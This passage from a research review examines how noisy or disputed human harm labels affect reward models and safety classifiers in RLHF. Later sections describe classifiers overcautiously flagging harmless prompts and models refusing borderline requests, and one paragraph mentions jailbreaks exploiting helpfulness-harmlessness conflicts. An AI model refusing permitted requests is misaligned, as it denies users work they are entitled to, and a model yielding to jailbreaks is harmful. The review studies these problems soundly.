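### Errors on close calls

People contradict themselves most on hard choices, so their errors aren't spread evenly. Wu therefore sorted the pairs by the gap between their two scores and reversed the labels on either the 30% with the largest gaps or the 30% with the smallest. Reversing the large-gap pairs had little effect on the reward models, but reversing the small-gap pairs wiped out nearly all they had learned.

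Wu reversed the labels on all the close pairs, which is harsher than ordinary rater error because it teaches the model the opposite preference. Raters who guess on close pairs get about half of them wrong, which removes information. They would reverse most of the labels only if most of them shared the same mistake. Gao and colleagues also tested errors that were more common on close pairs, without reversing most of those pairs, and found about the same damage as from evenly spread errors.

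*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) seems to contradict Wu. It found that the 20% of pairs with the weakest preferences made the reward model worse, and that reversing their labels made it better. The results may differ because the studies identified weak preferences differently. If the weakest 20% were mostly pairs whose labels conflicted with the reward model's scores, reversing them would have corrected mistakes. *RLTHF* (2025) similarly reversed the 25% of labels in Anthropic's dataset that conflicted with a model's judgments, and DPO training on the revised labels gave better results than training on the originals.

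Other methods give doubtful labels less weight instead of reversing them. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) simulated labeling errors whose likelihood depended on the pair of responses being compared. Ordinary DPO lost accuracy faster than methods designed for noisy labels. The paper's own method estimates how likely each label is to be wrong, and its estimates closely matched the simulated error rates. They can't be checked this way for real raters, whose error rates are unknown.

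Gao and colleagues found that discarding close pairs improved the final model when errors were concentrated on those pairs, even though it removed more than half the data. This supports Anthropic's decision to drop the weakest grade of preference. But the researchers identified close pairs with the same reward model that defined the correct labels, and real developers have no such model.

All these methods could remove useful information from harm labels. Raters with a settled minority view will contradict the model's prediction just as careless raters do, so reversing or discounting their labels would remove their opinion along with the errors. Discarding close pairs would also remove many of the borderline requests the model most needs to learn about.

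### Why the order of the scores matters most

A shrunken gap between scores has less effect on the final model than one might expect. If answers A and B score *a* and *b*, and RLHF's penalty for drifting from the original model has weight λ, the model with the highest reward after that penalty satisfies

odds of A over B = original odds × e^((a − b)/λ)

Suppose 60% of raters prefer A, which gives it a lead of 0.41 points, and the original model was equally likely to give either answer. With λ at 0.1, the fully trained model would give A 98% of the time. If random errors halved the lead, it would still give A 88% of the time. Bai and colleagues used a λ of only 0.001, at which even a tiny lead would eventually make the model give the higher-scoring answer almost every time. Real training stops well before this point, but it still shifts the model toward that answer.

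The final model can therefore answer consistently even when its raters split 60/40 on the labels. Errors do the most harm when they reverse the order of the scores, which happens most easily on close calls.

### Merging raters with different standards

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when raters apply different standards and the data don't record who applied which, a reward model learns to rank answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average probability of winning against the other answers in the data. The proof assumes unlimited data in which raters compare every pair equally often.

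Suppose raters compare three answers to the fireworks request: a full answer, general safety advice, and a refusal. Sixty percent rank them in that order. The other 40% rank the advice first, the refusal second, and the full answer last.

| Answer | Beats full answer | Beats advice | Beats refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Safety advice | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
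| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model will score the advice highest, although most raters prefer the full answer to the advice. If the developers had not included a refusal, the full answer would have scored highest. When raters disagree, which answer scores highest can depend on which answers the developers happened to collect.

The Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel. If the 60% only slightly prefer the full answer and the 40% consider it dangerous, each rater's choice counts equally. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that raters could exploit the rule. In the example, the 60% could make the full answer win by pretending to prefer the refusal to the advice. The averages would then be 60% for the full answer, 50% for the refusal and 40% for the advice.

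Their alternative is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They trained it on Anthropic's mix of raters' choices about helpfulness and harm, without indicating which were which. Its scores were uncertain where helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. Many jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, exploit that conflict. When the researchers penalised uncertain scores, the reward model favoured jailbroken answers much less often. The conflict in this test came from asking raters two different questions, so the test doesn't show how well the method handles disagreement among raters about harm itself.

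### Models trained on real harm labels

Anthropic's 2022 models show that models can learn from labels with low agreement. Despite the 63% agreement, the final reward model matched 74% of the labels in a test set where about half the choices concerned harm, close to the most optimistic ceiling of 75.5%. The sample that gave the 63% figure may have been harder than the rest of the data, or the reward model may have learned the habits of the few raters who produced most of the data.

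The harm labels clearly contained information. Reward models trained only on helpfulness did far worse than chance at predicting harm choices, probably because the more helpful answer to a dangerous request is usually the more harmful one. Reward models trained on both kinds of choice could predict both, and they gave lower scores to chatbot replies labeled harmful in a separate dataset. Crowdworkers also found it much easier to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot trained only for helpfulness than from one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

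Dai and colleagues had similar results with Safe RLHF, whose raters agreed on 66.5% of harm rankings. In the first round, the cost model predicted 74% of these rankings correctly. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%. From the second round on, researchers also added training prompts from their attacks on the model, so the labels weren't the only cause of the drop.

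Dai and colleagues also trained a model on raters' overall preferences instead of separate judgments of harm and helpfulness. It became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF, according to GPT-4's comparisons. Raters' better agreement on the separate labels may have contributed to this difference, but Safe RLHF also used safe/unsafe labels and adjusted the weight given to harm during training. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights with separate labels, and none did as well as Safe RLHF, so adjusting the weight probably explains part of its advantage.

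The harm rankings were useful despite the modest agreement. When Dai and colleagues replaced the cost model with a plain safety classifier, harmlessness improved much less.

The choice of training prompts may matter as much as who labels the answers. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models on labels from automated evaluators, using attack prompts aimed at each model's current weaknesses. This made the models safer than training them on about 70,000 human-labeled examples did, and it used as little as an eleventh of the data. Because both the prompts and the labels differed, the result doesn't show that the automated labels were more reliable.

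### Relabeling and predicting individual raters

Ferrao and colleagues tested whether new human labels improve a safety classifier by changing only the labels and keeping the prompts and training method the same. The classifier's mean F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts it catches with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, was 0.800 with the original WildGuardMix labels and 0.811 with the students' labels. Adding the students' descriptions of what each user wanted raised it to 0.822.

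These gains are small considering that the students had changed 27.5% of the labels in the dataset. They may also be partly due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals that Ferrao and colleagues give for two of their other classifiers extend about 0.012 on either side of the score, slightly more than the gain from relabeling. However, the benchmarks have their own labels, and one of them comes from the team that created WildGuardMix. A classifier that learned the students' standard could lose points on these benchmarks for answers the students would consider correct.

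Another approach is to predict each rater's scores instead of one average. In *PluriHarms*, GPT-4.1 had an error of 20 points when given examples of the rater's own scores. Average scores barely helped, with an error of 25 points compared with 26 without any examples. GPT-5's error was no lower than 20 points. A written summary of the rater's values was less useful than the rater's scores, with an error of 23 points.

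Some of the 20-point error must come from raters' inconsistency, which no model could predict. When its verdicts were counted as 0 or 100, WildGuard, a classifier built to label prompts safe or unsafe, was off by 40 points, about the same as random guessing. Using its estimated probability of harm instead reduced the error to 36 points. A company that knew individuals' views would still have to decide whether its model should refuse, unless it wanted different refusals for different users.

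### Over-refusal and inconsistent refusal

None of these experiments varied the errors in harm labels and then counted refusals on borderline requests, so their evidence about over-refusal is indirect. It mostly points to causes other than disagreement over labels. Anthropic's early models and the model that OpenAI trained on human safety ratings, both described earlier, seem to have become overcautious mainly because of gaps in their training data.

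Classifiers can be overcautious too. Ferrao and colleagues examined one classifier's errors on real chatbot conversations and found that it had flagged many harmless prompts because they contained alarming words. In some cases it had described the user's harmless goal correctly and still labeled the prompt harmful. Rewarding another classifier for describing users' goals accurately, as well as for correct labels, raised its F1 from 0.904 to 0.958 on XSTest, a benchmark designed to reveal exaggerated caution. The human labels stayed the same, so correcting them isn't the only way to improve a classifier's judgments.

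Disagreement is a more plausible cause of inconsistent refusals. Suppose a dataset contains 11 near-identical pairs about fireworks, each judged by a different rater, and 60% of all raters would prefer the refusal. In about a quarter of such datasets, most of the 11 raters would prefer the full answer. If 90% of all raters preferred the refusal, this would happen about 3 times in 10,000. Two companies that followed the same procedure with different raters could therefore train models that each behave consistently and agree on clear requests, but differ on fireworks.

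A direct test would have several groups of raters label the same borderline prompts, train a separate copy of a model on each group's labels, and count how often the copies disagreed about whether to refuse. Training more copies on one group's labels with different random seeds would show how much disagreement occurs even with identical labels.
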